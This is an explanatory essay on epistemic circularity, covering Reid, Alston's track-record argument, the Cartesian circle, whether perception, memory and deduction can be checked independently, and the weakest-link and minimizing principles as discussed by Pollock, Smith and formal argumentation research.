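# Can an Agent's Reliability Be Verified Without Presupposing It? The Minimizing Principle and Trust in a Cognitive Faculty

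## Why does checking one's own reliability look circular?

Epistemic circularity is the use of beliefs from a source to support the claim that the source is reliable. For example, a person might trust their memory because they remember it serving them well. The problem belongs to epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief. The American philosopher William Alston named it in the 1980s, but the worry is much older.

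The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid gave the best-known statement of this circularity problem. He asked whether anyone could prove that the human faculties for telling truth from error are not deceptive. Reid remarked that if people doubted a man's honesty, it would be ridiculous to settle the matter by asking him whether he was honest. He thought it just as absurd to use reasoning to show that reason is trustworthy. Even a mathematical proof would not help, because anyone judging the proof would have to trust their own reason.

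The man's answer is useless because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains, he would say yes whether he was honest or not. Suppose half the men in a town are honest and an inquirer asks each of them whether he is. They all say yes, the honest men truthfully and the others falsely. Half of those who said yes are honest, which the inquirer already knew. An answer is evidence about honesty only if honest and dishonest men give it at different rates, so the man's yes gives the inquirer no new reason to think he is honest, even if he is.

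Perception, memory and reasoning are less obviously in the man's position, and the dispute over whether they are depends on a few terms.

### The terms of the problem

Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, describes a belief source, or faculty, as a disposition to respond to a certain kind of psychological input, such as an experience or another belief, with a corresponding belief. For example, when someone seems to see a tree ahead, they normally come to believe that there is one. Vision, memory, deduction and introspection (awareness of one's own present states of mind) are all belief sources. One can define a source widely (sense perception as a whole) or narrowly (recognising trees at close range), and the wide and narrow sources may differ in reliability. Alston uses wide sources for his examples but thinks the problem of circularity arises however widely or narrowly one defines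 them.

Reliability is a source's tendency to give mostly true beliefs in the conditions where it is normally used. A reliable source need not work everywhere, so human eyesight can count as reliable even though an all-powerful demon could fool it. Because reliability is a tendency and not a record, a source that has hardly been used may be reliable, while a run of lucky guesses does not make the guesser reliable. Alston allows that a good record under normal conditions is strong evidence of reliability, but someone still has to infer the reliability from the record.

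Justification is the support a belief has, and it comes in degrees. A person standing in the rain has more justification for believing it is raining than a person indoors who has noticed a wet umbrella. Reid observed that the senses, memory and reasoning produce belief in various degrees, with certainty as the highest. Philosophers dispute whether degrees of justification behave like probabilities. The answer affects the minimizing principle, according to which an argument gives its conclusion no more justification than the least justified thing it depends on.

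A presupposition is something an argument depends on that is not stated as a premise. For example, a detective might reason that the getaway car was red and Jones owns only a blue car, so the getaway car was not Jones's. The claims about the two cars are premises, because the detective states them and draws the conclusion from them. The detective does not mention the eyesight of the witness who saw the getaway car, but if the witness cannot tell red from blue, the detective has little reason to accept the first premise. The witness's eyesight is therefore a presupposition of the argument.

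Philosophers also disagree about what justifies a belief. Internalists hold that whatever justifies a belief must be accessible to the believer through reflection, while externalists hold that facts the believer cannot access can be enough. On reliabilism, a leading externalist theory, a belief is justified if and only if a sufficiently reliable source caused it, and the believer need not have any opinion about that source. One consideration in its favour, given in Lemos (2005), *Epistemology, Circularity in*, is that young children and animals seem to know a good deal by perception while knowing very little about perception. A case of Alston's counts against it. Someone observes as carefully as anyone could ask, but in abnormal conditions they cannot detect, so their way of forming beliefs is unreliable. Many internalists would call this person's beliefs justified, but a simple reliabilist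 would not.

### The track-record argument

The most direct way to show that a source is reliable is to count its successes. Alston imagines a person who looks out of the kitchen window and comes to believe that there is a goldfinch outside. Alston wants to know whether the belief is correct, so he looks too, and there is the goldfinch. With enough checks of this kind he can put together an argument:

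1. At time t₁, person S₁ formed the perceptual belief that p₁, and p₁ is true.
2. At time t₂, person S₂ formed the perceptual belief that p₂, and p₂ is true.
3. The list continues in the same way through a large and carefully chosen sample.
4. Therefore, sense perception is a reliable source of belief.

Alston supposes for illustration that 97% of the beliefs in the sample turn out to be true. The argument looks fine as ordinary statistical reasoning, and it would be uncontroversial if it were about a brand of thermometer that could be checked against a better instrument.

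The first half of each premise is that somebody formed a belief, which that person can know by introspection and tell others. The second half is how things were outside the window, which is known by perception. The step from the sample to the general conclusion is induction, the inference from examined cases to unexamined ones. The argument looks circular because of the second halves, where Alston has used one person's eyesight to check another's.

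Goldman (2003), in *An Epistemological Approach to Argumentation*, gives a version in which the same person forms the beliefs and checks them. You look at the table, see a bowl and believe that a bowl is there. You notice that you formed this belief by sight, and since there is a bowl on the table, you count one success for sight out of one. Then you look in the closet, see a broom, and count two out of two.

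The two versions have the same form, but only Alston's could have produced a bad score. Goldman's version uses the same glance to form a belief and to confirm it, so the score will be perfect however poor the eyes are. This is the same defect as in asking the man whether he is honest. Alston's version also relies on perception throughout, but it checks the first look with a second, which can give a different result, and his 97% leaves room for some failures. The charge of circularity applies equally to both versions, which is some reason to think that circularity cannot fully explain what is wrong with self-checking.

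### Three kinds of circularity

The simplest kind of circular argument includes its conclusion among its premises, as in "p, q and r; therefore p". Alston calls this logical circularity, and epistemologists now usually call it premise circularity. Such an argument is valid, since the conclusion cannot be false if the premises are true, but Lemos explains why it can never add justification. A reasoner who has no justification for p cannot get it from the premise p, and one who already has it gains no more from the argument.

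The track-record argument does not have this fault, because its stated premises include no claim about the reliability of perception. Goldman rejects the objection that the reasoner assumes such a claim as an unspoken premise, because a person can rely on a source without believing that it is reliable. People may use their eyes for years without ever asking whether eyesight is reliable, just as they use many psychological faculties about which they have no beliefs at all.

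The track-record argument is epistemically circular, because accepting its premises presupposes its conclusion. Alston points out that if he asks himself why he is entitled to the premises, he has to answer that perception is reliable, and that he would eventually have to give a persistent critic the same answer. He adds that someone who sincerely doubted perception could not rationally come to trust it through this argument, because they would doubt every premise too. The circularity arises because humans can only find out about things like goldfinches in a garden through perception, not because of the argument's logical form or the meaning of its premises. Creatures with some non-sensory access to the garden could use the same argument without circularity.

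"Presupposes" is ambiguous here. Alston describes an assumption that people make in practice, when they act as though perception were reliable. Goldman, building on Alston's later work, defines the circularity by a condition on the world. An argument is epistemically circular for its user when the user's beliefs in the premises are justified only if the conclusion is true. Neither description requires the user to have prior justification for believing that perception is reliable. Much of the later debate is about whether the user needs that as well, and this question roughly divides those who think such arguments are hopeless from those who think some of them can succeed.

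The remaining kind, rule circularity, lies in the step from premises to conclusion. Suppose someone argues that induction has mostly worked so far and will therefore go on working. The premise is only about the past, so a person could accept it without having a view about the future. But the step from past to future is an induction, so the argument uses the rule it is meant to support. Deduction raises the same problem. Alston (1985), in *Thomas Reid on Epistemic Principles*, asks how anyone could argue for the reliability of reason without relying on their ability to draw valid inferences.

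One problem with rule circularity is that it can also support bad rules. A gambler might follow the rule that whatever has usually failed in the past will succeed next time. The rule itself has usually failed, so by its own standard there is good reason to expect it to succeed next time. This defence has the same structure as the defence of induction by its past success, so if induction deserves more trust than the gambler's rule, something other than this structure has to explain why.

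### The Cartesian circle

The classic case is René Descartes's *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641). Descartes wanted to find beliefs he could not doubt even if he supposed that a powerful being was deceiving him. He was certain that he was a thinking thing, and the only explanation he could find for his certainty was that he perceived this clearly and distinctly. He tentatively drew the general rule that whatever he perceived clearly and distinctly was true. Then he doubted the rule, since God might have made him err even about what he perceived this way. To remove the doubt, he set out to prove that God exists and is not a deceiver.

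Readers objected before the book had even appeared. Marin Mersenne, who collected the second set of objections printed with it, pointed out that Descartes had claimed to know that he was a thinking thing before he had proved that God exists, although on his own account all certainty depended on that proof. Antoine Arnauld pressed a similar complaint. Lemos sets out the difficulty as a pair of claims to which Descartes seems committed:

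- He can be certain that his clear and distinct perceptions are true only if he is first certain that a non-deceiving God exists.
- He can be certain that a non-deceiving God exists only if he is first certain that his clear and distinct perceptions are true.

If both are correct, he can never be certain of either, because he would have to be certain of each before he could be certain of the other.

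Descartes answered that he needed God to vouch only for conclusions he remembered proving, when he no longer had the proof in mind. While he was attending to a step, he could be certain of it without any guarantee. This reply rejects the second of the two claims and, if it works, removes the circularity.

Descartes's proof of God's existence is epistemically circular. It is meant to show that clear and distinct perceptions can be trusted, but each step rests only on his clear and distinct perception that it is true. Reid objected that if our faculties are deceptive, they may deceive us in this proof as easily as in any other. If we may trust them here without a guarantee, he could not see why we should need one elsewhere. Reid thought that everyone, including Descartes, has to take the trustworthiness of their faculties for granted, and he did not conclude that people ought to distrust them.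 He suspected that Descartes was content with so weak an argument because he had never seriously doubted the conclusion.

### Two questions to keep apart

Reid's objection makes one claim about what Descartes had to use and another about what he could achieve by using it. These claims are easy to confuse, and Alston discusses them separately.

We can often check a faculty without using it. For example, a person who is unsure of their sense of smell can look at a gas detector. Perception as a whole is harder to check this way, and Alston suspects that every otherwise good argument for its reliability will take some of its premises from perception.

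The other question is whether a check that does use the faculty can justify anything. Reid's comparison with a man vouching for his own honesty suggests that it cannot. Alston is as pessimistic as Reid about finding an outside check on perception, but he argues that a track-record argument can justify someone in believing that perception is reliable, provided that they did not need this justification to accept the premises. The lack of an outside check matters much less than it seems to if he is right, but if he is wrong, no amount of checking can support a faculty that can be checked only by its own outputs.

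## Must every check on a faculty use that same faculty?

Alston suspected that nobody can check perception as a whole without using it. To support this, he surveys the ways people might try and looks for where each one depends on somebody's senses.

### The goldfinch at the window

Alston checked for the goldfinch outside the kitchen window by looking for himself. If he asks someone else to look instead, he is trusting their eyesight, and his own hearing when they report back.

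A camera pointed at the window could keep a continuous record with nobody watching, but someone would have to look at the photographs to learn what it recorded. If a second machine read the photographs and a third recorded its output, a person would still have to look at a dial or a screen to learn the result.

Alston's most roundabout check is modelled on the discovery of Neptune. Astronomers used Newtonian mechanics to work out that the planet existed and where it was before anyone had seen it. Perhaps a very advanced ecology could show in the same way that there must have been a goldfinch at the window at that moment. This check would rely on perception twice, because ecologists would have built their theory on observations and would need further observations of the surroundings, such as the weather that morning, to apply it to this garden.

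The camera and the theory are still real checks on the person at the window. Someone who mistook a sparrow for a goldfinch in poor light might see the mistake in a photograph. But a photograph cannot show that perception in general is reliable, because people have to use perception to see what is in it.

### Prediction, control, agreement and language

Other arguments for the reliability of perception appeal to its overall success rather than comparing beliefs with facts one at a time. People who rely on their senses can predict events and thereby control them, and independent observers usually agree about what is in front of them. This would be strange if the senses were mostly wrong, and Alston grants that such success looks like a sign of reliability.

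But people find out whether a prediction came true by looking. A cook who turns down the gas to stop a pan boiling over has to watch the pan to see whether it worked. Observers have to listen to one another to find out whether they agree. Predictions can also seem to come true in a vivid dream, and companions can seem to agree, so apparent success is only as reliable as the senses used to detect it.

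An argument from language seems to avoid this problem. Alston, who credits it mainly to conversation with the philosopher Peter van Inwagen and to his unpublished writings, traces its central idea to Ludwig Wittgenstein. Sosna (2021), in *Epistemic circularity and non-inferential justification*, lays out a version that runs, slightly simplified, as follows:

1. If perception were unreliable, there could be no public language.
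2. If there were no public language, no words would have meaning.
3. If no words had meaning, nobody could ask whether perception is reliable.
4. People do ask whether perception is reliable.
5. Therefore, perception is reliable.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and none of them looks like a report of an observation. The problem is premise 1. Unreliable senses would rule out a public language if people could learn one only by hearing what speakers say and seeing what they are talking about. Thinking alone cannot establish that, because for all it can show, people might be born with a common language. We know that they are not because we have observed how people learn to speak. A defender of the argument therefore has to leave premise 1 unsupported or support it by perception.

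### Basic sources

Alston calls a source of belief basic if any argument for its reliability that is cogent, apart from possible circularity, will use premises drawn from that source. He thinks it plausible that perception, memory, introspection, deduction and induction are basic. A basic source need not be reliable, since the definition only concerns where arguments for its reliability get their premises.

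Alston says he has not proved that perception is basic, or even that any source is. A survey of failed arguments cannot show that every possible argument will fail. He leaves room for an argument that uses only a priori premises, which a person can know without observing the world. In a later reply to critics, he wrote that he did not think such an argument could succeed. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga thought that Alston had come as close to establishing his conclusion about perception as philosophers ever come to establishing anything important.

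An a priori argument for the reliability of perception would need at least one premise that could have been false but that the reasoner can know without using the senses. This is because the reliability of perception is contingent, since there could have been creatures whose senses mostly misled them, and nothing contingent follows by deduction from necessary truths alone. Descartes started from the fact that he was thinking, and the argument from language starts from the fact that someone is asking a question. The reasoner must then infer facts about the outside world from this premise, using only principles that do not rest on observation. Descartes relied on a God who does not deceive, and the argument from language relies on a claim about how people can learn to speak.

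If such an argument worked, perception would not be basic. But anyone who accepted perception because of it would be trusting their reason instead, and their memory as well if the argument was long.

### Wide and narrow faculties

Many of the checks in Alston's survey fail only because perception is such a wide faculty. A straight stick half under water looks bent, but a person who runs a hand along it can feel that it is straight. Touch corrects sight without relying on it. Similarly, someone who doubts their colour vision could use a colour meter that reads its results aloud.

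In *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?*, Lynch and Silva (2016) hold that an argument for a source's reliability is circular only for a thinker who needs that source to justify a premise. Someone who can feel that a stick is straight does not need sight to know it, so checking sight by touch is not circular for them.

A critic of Alston might appeal to narrow faculties to deny that the track-record argument is circular. The critic could say that a person can accept that there is a goldfinch outside by relying only on their eyesight for birds at close range, not on perception in general. Alston concedes this about any single premise. But an argument for perception in general needs cases from every sense and every kind of thing that people perceive. Together, the narrow assumptions behind these cases amount to the assumption that perception in general is reliable.

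Whether a faculty can be checked from outside therefore depends partly on how broadly it is defined. Touch can serve as an outside check on sight, but not on perception as a whole, which includes touch. Defining perception this broadly is not arbitrary, because it then covers every way humans observe their surroundings. A more narrowly defined faculty can usually be checked by another, though the check is weaker the more likely the two are to go wrong together.

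### Memory

Single memories are easy to check. A person who remembers parking on the third floor can go and look for the car, or find the ticket where they wrote down the floor number. Psychologists do this on a larger scale. In an experiment described in Moon's *Skepticism and Memory*, people studied lists of related words, such as "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream", and later recalled seeing "sleep", which was not on the list. The experimenters could detect the error from the list itself, without trusting anyone's recollection of it. Such errors are less surprising if, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory* describes, remembering an event means partly reconstructing it rather than retrieving a stored record.

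Memory as a whole is much harder to check from outside, because even perception usually draws on it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone looks at the sky and judges that the sunset is beautiful. The justification for this new judgement depends on older beliefs, such as that it is evening and not morning. Asking another person does not help, because testimony takes time and a listener needs memory to know what the speaker has said, as Michael Tooley's *Epistemology Notes* point out. Even the parking ticket may not be fully outside memory. On the theory of extended cognition, a person's mind can include tools such as a notebook, and *Extended circularity* argues that this theory leads to a new kind of epistemic circularity.

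The economist Roy Harrod looked for a check on memory quick enough to avoid presupposing that memory is reliable. In 1942 he proposed that a person could see a flash of lightning, predict from memory that it would end, and see it end, all within the specious present, the short stretch of time that we experience as "now". Moon objects that one success is far too little to show that memory is generally reliable, and that adding a second would require remembering the first. He thinks every argument for memory's reliability is either too simple to justify that conclusion or so sophisticated that following it takes long enough to require memory. Arguments for the reliability of perception do not have this problem, because a person could follow a long one with their eyes shut.

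In *The Reliability of Memory*, Hasan considers someone who hears the opening of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, seems to remember how it continues, and then hears it continue that way. Of the endless experiences they could have had, they had the one their memory led them to expect. Hasan argues that the best explanation for this single match is that the memory is correct because of a real connection with past experience, and that this connection makes other memories likely to be correct too. Similarly, if a man correctly tells you which number between zero and a billion you are thinking of, you do not need to see him do it again before you suspect he has a method.

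One objection is that the same reasoning would support clairvoyance. Suppose Norman suddenly feels that the President is in New York, and the television news confirms it. One success should not convince him that he is clairvoyant. Hasan replies that New York was a fairly likely place for the President to be, so the match is not very surprising, whereas a match between memory and experience is surprising if we assume nothing about the world.

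Hasan accepts that the argument may give only modest support, and he applies it only to apparent memories of past experiences, not to memory for facts. The philosopher Laurence BonJour thinks that people need memory to keep track of their reasons for all but the simplest beliefs, which raises another difficulty. Hearing the music match one's expectation may take only a moment, but deciding that reliable memory explains the match better than any rival theory seems to take longer, because one has to hold the rivals in mind and compare them. Hasan's argument may therefore provide a small first check on one kind of memory, but it is doubtful that anyone could assess the argument without using memory.

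Frise and McCain (2020), in *Forgetting memory skepticism*, defend the weaker claim that memory is conditionally reliable, meaning that it tends to give out true beliefs when true beliefs went in. They point out that a sceptic who says our memory beliefs are unjustified has to admit that memory works well enough for us to have beliefs at all. They argue that the simplest explanation of this is that memory mostly leaves beliefs unchanged. Similarly, if a cauliflower comes out of the refrigerator cold, the simplest explanation is that the refrigerator works, not that it works only for cauliflower. Even if Frise and McCain are right, something else has to check whether the beliefs were true when they went in. They also admit that any case for trusting memory will plausibly rely on memory, because making the case takes time.

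Moon cites an argument by the philosopher Kourken Michaelian that declarative memory, which stores facts and events, is a separate system from the nondeclarative memory behind skills and conditioned responses. If so, a person could check declarative memory without circularity by using only nondeclarative memory. But it is hard to see how anyone could weigh evidence using only the kind of memory involved in skills such as riding a bicycle.

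### Introspection and induction

Other people can check introspection when a state of mind shows in behaviour. Alston mentions that the way a colleague looks, talks and acts can give him good reason to think the colleague is angry. If they sincerely deny it, Alston has perceptual evidence that the colleague's introspection is wrong.

This kind of check has two limits. A passing thought may leave no outward trace. People also learn which signs go with anger partly from what angry people say about themselves, and partly by noticing their own anger. Brain scans have the second limit too, because researchers learn which experience goes with a pattern of brain activity largely by asking people what they are experiencing.

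Particular inductive methods are easy to test. A forecaster who predicts rain from the direction of the wind can compare the predictions with what happened. But trusting the method tomorrow because of its record requires another induction.

Deduction can provide part of an outside check on induction. It can prove that most large samples closely resemble the population they come from. But to use this fact, a person has to assume that their own sample is typical, and no sample of weather includes tomorrow's. Harrod thought that reason alone could justify induction, which would mean that induction is not basic. Philosophers have disputed whether reason can do this since David Hume raised the problem in the eighteenth century.

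### Deduction

People check one another's deductions all the time. A mathematician asks a colleague to read a proof, or runs a program that checks each step. A child tests a sum by counting beads. A truth table is a mechanical test for some simple forms of argument. It lists every combination of truth and falsity for the parts of the argument, and the form is valid if no row has true premises and a false conclusion.

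These checks catch real mistakes, but learning anything from them takes an inference. Someone who has finished a truth table still has to reason that a form is valid if no row has true premises and a false conclusion, that this form has no such row, and that it is therefore valid. Someone who uses the program has to reason that it accepts only correct proofs, that it accepted this one, and that this proof is therefore correct. Both inferences are deductions, though they are so short that people hardly notice making them. Finding a fault also takes deduction, because someone has to reason that a valid form never leads from truths to a falsehood, that this form did, and that it is therefore not valid.

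Induction cannot replace deduction, because it cannot establish that a form of argument is valid. Observing a thousand arguments of the same form with true premises and true conclusions would support the claim that the form usually works. But a valid deduction is supposed to make a false conclusion impossible when the premises are true, and no number of observed cases can establish that. Even applying a rule about all arguments of this form to a new one requires a deduction from the general rule to the particular case.

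Deduction is the hardest faculty to check because any deductive argument for trusting it must use it. Someone who had lost all trust in their senses could perhaps still follow an argument for trusting them, but someone who had lost all trust in deduction could not use any deductive argument to regain it, whatever its premises were about. Alston's definition of a basic source does not quite capture this problem, because it concerns where premises come from, while the problem here is rule circularity, in which an argument uses the rule of inference it is meant to support. Logicians have exact results on the related question of whether a formal system can prove its own soundness.

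### Checking the faculties in turn

Alston argues that the faculties cannot all be verified by checking one another, even though touch can check sight and perception can check memory. If a source is not basic, the reasons for trusting it come from another source, and one can then ask why that source should be trusted. Humans have only so many sources of belief, so the questioner soon reaches a basic source or returns to one already used. In the second case, Alston says, the reasoning is still circular, though the circle is slightly larger.

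Sosna illustrates this with a person who has only two sources and uses the second to check whether the first is reliable. To check the second, they have only the first, whose reliability was the original question. Adding a third source only postpones the difficulty. Sosna concludes that if a source can justify beliefs without help from other sources, establishing its reliability ultimately requires using its own outputs.

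Sosna's example supports a weaker conclusion, that people cannot establish the reliability of all their faculties at once without relying on at least one of them. It does not show that each faculty can be checked only by itself. People can check by touch, without using sight, whether a stick is as it looks. Alston states the limit more carefully. He allows that people may be able to set aside and argue for any single assumption, but he thinks they cannot do this with all their assumptions together.

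We therefore seem to have no completely independent check on perception, memory or reasoning as a whole. The case for this is much stronger for deduction than for perception, where it rests on the failure of the arguments people have tried. Narrower faculties, such as colour vision or memory for lists of words, often have at least partly independent checks, some of which have revealed errors.

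## Can a conclusion be better justified than its weakest presupposition?

Every known argument that perception is reliable seems to presuppose that it is. If the minimizing principle is true, such an argument cannot make its conclusion better justified than its least justified premise or presupposition.

The detective in the earlier example rules out Jones's blue car because a witness saw a red one. Suppose the detective has excellent evidence about Jones's car and knows exactly what the witness said, but has only weak evidence that the witness can tell red from blue. The argument then seems to support its conclusion only weakly, however good the rest of the evidence is.

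One can read the principle in three ways:

- On the contribution reading, it limits what a single argument can give. The detective's argument cannot by itself justify its conclusion better than the detective is justified in trusting the witness's colour vision.
- On the total reading, it limits a belief's justification from all sources together. If the detective's belief rests on the witness's colour vision, it can never be better justified than trust in that colour vision, whatever else supports it.
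- On the bare reading, degrees do not matter. A belief is justified only if everything it rests on is justified too.

Suppose a second witness wrote down the number plate, and it is not Jones's. On the contribution reading, the detective now has a strong argument as well as the weak one and can be nearly certain. On the total reading, the belief stays weak as long as it rests partly on the first witness. The detective could then improve the belief by forgetting the first witness, which is absurd, since the two witnesses agree. A defender could restrict the total reading to beliefs whose supports all depend on the same weak point. This narrower version is harder to dismiss, and it matters here because the known arguments for trusting perception all rely on perception.

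### The weakest link principle

Theophrastus, who succeeded Aristotle as head of his school, held that the conclusion of a syllogism is never stronger than its weaker premise. From one premise that must be true and another that merely is true, he would infer only that the conclusion is true, not that it must be. Later logicians turned this into the maxim that the conclusion always follows the weaker part. Reid applied the idea to evidence, writing in *Of Reasoning* that the final conclusion of a chain of reasoning has no more evidence than its weakest link, however strong the others are.

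In *Plausible Reasoning* (1976), the philosopher Nicholas Rescher gave a rule for reasoning from sources of differing reliability. It says that the conclusion of a valid argument is at least as plausible as its least plausible premise. This rule is easy to confuse with Reid's remark, but it sets a lower limit on the conclusion, while Reid's remark sets an upper limit. Anyone who accepts both must hold that the conclusion is exactly as good as the weakest premise.

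The American philosopher John Pollock defended this equality. *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification* (Pollock 2001) sets out his weakest link principle, which applies to an argument when no other arguments bear on its conclusion. Under this principle, the degree to which the argument justifies its conclusion is the minimum of its premises' degrees of justification and its reasons' strengths. Suppose a person is justified to degree 5 in believing that a vase looks red, and that looking red is a reason of strength 3 for being red. The argument then justifies the belief that the vase is red to degree 3.

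Pollock holds that people who deduce something from justified beliefs are justified in believing it, however many premises they used, so a deduced conclusion can never be less justified than its weakest premise. He extends this to other reasoning by turning each uncertain step into a premise. Someone looking at the vase could accept, on the basis of the reason alone, that if the vase looks red then it is red. This new premise is as justified as the reason is strong, and the rest of the reasoning is deduction.

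This argument supports Rescher's floor but not Reid's ceiling. In a later paper, *Defeasible Reasoning and Degrees of Justification*, Pollock adds that a conjunction, such as "it is cold and it is raining", cannot be better justified than either of its parts. That is hard to deny, but it covers only conjunctions. The ceiling is open to doubt for the many valid arguments whose conclusions are logically much weaker than their premises.

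Pollock's principle also leaves out presuppositions. Someone who infers from a vase's appearance that it is red presupposes that the lighting is normal. If they learn that red lights are shining on the vase, its appearance no longer supports the conclusion. Pollock calls this information an undercutting defeater. It is no reason to think that the vase is not red, since red things also look red under red lights. On his theory, evidence against a presupposition can defeat an argument, but people do not need evidence for the presupposition. They can trust their eyes without evidence about the lighting.

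One can therefore accept the weakest link principle and reject the minimizing principle. The minimizing principle follows only if one adds that people need justification for their presuppositions as well as their premises.

### Justification and probability

If degrees of justification are probabilities, a conjunction is at most as well justified as its least justified member, and usually less so, because each extra claim is another chance to be wrong. For example, if twenty independent premises each have a probability of 0.95, the probability that all of them are true is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. The minimum rule would instead put the justification of their conjunction at 0.95.

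The gap between the two answers depends on how the errors are related. If we don't know how they are related, the probability that all twenty premises are true could be anything from 0 to 0.95. It is 0.95 if the premises are all true or all false together, like twenty readings from a thermometer that is either accurate or broken. All the risk then lies in one presupposition, and the minimum rule gives the right answer. The probability is 0 if exactly one premise has to be false, as when each premise is that a particular ticket will lose in a lottery where one of the twenty tickets must win.

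Pollock thinks the accumulation of risk shows that justification is not probability. He points out that an engineer building a bridge will readily use a hundred independent measurements to work out the size of a girder. If each measurement has a 0.99 probability of being correct, the probability that all of them are correct is only 0.37, so on the probabilistic view the engineer could not be justified in relying on them together.

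But the girder can be strong enough even if several of the hundred measurements are slightly off, because engineers expect errors and add a safety margin. The probability that it is strong enough may therefore be far higher than 0.37. An engineer who firmly believed that all hundred measurements were correct would be overconfident, since the chance of at least one mistake is 63%.

Pollock also uses an example from mathematics to argue that justification is not probability. In the probability calculus every necessary truth has a probability of 1, so if justification were probability, people would have been completely justified in believing Fermat's last theorem long before Andrew Wiles proved it. This is a good objection to treating justification as probability in every respect, but it does not show that risk fails to accumulate. The argument that risk accumulates relies only on the fact that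 a longer list of claims can go wrong in more ways.

Pollock's remaining argument is about computation. Multiplying probabilities is correct only for independent claims, so a mind that worked this way would have to track which of its beliefs are independent. It would also have to recognise that "P and Q" and "Q and P" are the same claim, or it would lose confidence merely by repeating itself. In more complicated cases, no algorithm can always tell whether two claims are logically equivalent. People arrive at degrees of justification quickly and without being aware of how, so he concludes that they must use something simple, like taking the minimum.

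This argument depends on Pollock's view that the correct degree of justification is, by definition, whatever this background process computes. Someone who thinks justification depends on how well the evidence supports a belief could agree with him about the process but conclude that people tend to be overconfident about conjunctions.

Martin Smith, in *The Logic of Epistemic Justification*, also wants the conjunction of justified beliefs to be justified, but he reaches this result differently. Suppose three reliable friends each promise to come to a party, and each is 95% likely to come, independently of the others. If a belief must be more than 90% probable to be justified, the host can justifiably believe that any two of them will come (0.9025) but not that all three will (0.857). Smith finds this strange. If the host could use the justified belief that one of the friends, Jen, will come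 as further evidence, the probability that all three will come would rise to 0.9025, and the host could justifiably believe that too.

Smith proposes that a belief is justified when it would need a special explanation if it were false. If any of the three friends failed to come, there would have to be an explanation, such as illness or car trouble, so the host is justified in believing that all three will come. This is plausible for three friends but much less so for three hundred. The same reasoning would justify the host in believing that all three hundred will come, even though it would be astonishing if none of them fell ill or had car trouble.

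Lotteries raise a similar problem for the minimum rule. In a fair lottery with a million tickets, each ticket is almost certain to lose. If people were justified in believing that each ticket will lose, the minimum rule would justify them in believing that no ticket will win, although they know that one will. Pollock answers that nobody is justified in believing that a particular ticket will lose, because the reasons for these beliefs defeat one another. For any ticket, the reason to think it will lose is matched by an equally good argument that all the others will lose and that it will therefore win.

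This answer may imply that many ordinary beliefs are unjustified. Someone who writes a careful book may have good evidence for each of its thousand claims and also know that books this long nearly always contain a mistake. If the writer's reasons defeated one another as the lottery reasons do, none of the thousand claims would be justified. Pollock replied elsewhere that the two cases differ because learning that one ticket lost makes the remaining tickets more likely to win, whereas learning that one claim in the book is true does not make the others more likely to be false.

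But some lotteries are like the book. Suppose someone buys one ticket in each of 5,000 lotteries, each with 1,000 tickets. Each ticket bought has a 99.9% chance of losing, whatever happens to the others. Pollock's reply seems to apply, so the buyer is justified in believing of each ticket that it will lose and, by the minimum rule, that they all will. Yet the chance that at least one will win is over 99%. It is also odd that the buyer would be justified in believing that a ticket will lose when considering it as one of these 5,000, but not as one of the 1,000 in its own lottery.

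The lotteries and the long lists of premises show that a conclusion can be much less justified than its weakest premise. This counts against a lower limit on the conclusion's justification, but it is compatible with the minimizing principle, which sets only an upper limit.

### Weakest links in conflict

Researchers in formal argumentation, a field of logic and AI, decide between two conflicting arguments by comparing their weakest links. *Weakest link, prioritized default logic and principles in argumentation* (Pardo, Yu et al., 2025) compares several versions of this method. In one example, a man was born in Scotland and loves fitness. People born in Scotland are usually Scottish (a rule of strength 1), Scots usually like whisky (strength 3), and fitness lovers usually do not (strength 2). The argument that he likes whisky has a weakest link of strength 1, so it loses to the argument from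 fitness, whose only link has strength 2. Some researchers compare the last links instead, and the argument that he likes whisky then wins because its last link has strength 3.

The weakest-link method accepts that the man is Scottish, since nothing counts against it. If someone then adds this conclusion to the list of established facts, the argument for whisky no longer needs the rule of strength 1, so its weakest link now has strength 3 and it wins. The verdict has changed even though nobody has learned anything new about the man. Pardo and colleagues prove that all three of the weakest-link methods they study can produce this kind of reversal. Similarly, a person who treats a weakly supported presupposition as settled will overrate everything that rests on it.

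Another problem arises when two opposing arguments have the same weakest link. Suppose a blurred photograph suggests that a bird is a certain kind of penguin. According to a good field guide, these penguins nest in burrows, and according to a poor one, they nest in the open. Both arguments depend on the photograph, which is weaker evidence than either guide, so the simple minimum rule makes them equally strong. But anyone who had to choose would follow the better guide. A variant called disjoint weakest link avoids this problem by ignoring what the arguments share and comparing the rest.

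It is reasonable to ignore the photograph when deciding which of the two conclusions to prefer. But doing so does not make either conclusion well justified, because the bird may not be a penguin. Similarly, a person can have good reason to prefer one perceptual belief to another without having settled how far to trust perception.

Pardo and colleagues also compare these methods with prioritized default logic, an older system that applies the strongest usable rule at each step. Disjoint weakest link gives the same results as this system when no two rules are equally strong, but not when ties are possible. They prove that no method that compares two arguments only by the strengths of their rules can match the older system in general. An argument's quality may therefore depend on more than its own links, which is another reason to doubt that its weakest link alone determines it.

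### Several arguments for one conclusion

Pollock holds that a belief with several independent arguments in its favour is exactly as justified as the best of them would make it. Most people would say instead that two independent arguments for a conclusion are better than one.

Pollock's explanation of why it seems otherwise is ingenious. Suppose two people come in from outside and each says it is raining. The listener has one argument from each report and a third from their agreement, since people who report independently and agree are usually right. Pollock thinks the third argument is the strongest and accounts for all the added support. If the listener knew that the two were jokers who became unreliable in each other's company, their agreement would make rain less likely, and the listener would have less reason to believe it was raining after the second report than after the first.

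He admits that some cases are harder to explain in this way. In one, a patient's symptoms make lactose intolerance 60% likely. A positive result on one test would raise this to 70%, and a positive result on another would raise it to 75%. If both tests are positive, most people would say that the diagnosis is better supported than by either test alone, even if nobody has studied patients who test positive on both. The probability is about 82% if the tests' errors are independent, but if the tests go wrong together, the second may add nothing. This problem of dependence is part of the reason Pollock denies that arguments for the same conclusion add to each other's strength. If they did, one could strengthen a belief by restating the same argument in different words.

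This is a good reason to check that arguments are independent before adding them up, but it doesn't show that independent arguments never add up. Reid himself compared the combined force of many probable arguments to a rope, which can bear a weight that none of its threads could bear alone.

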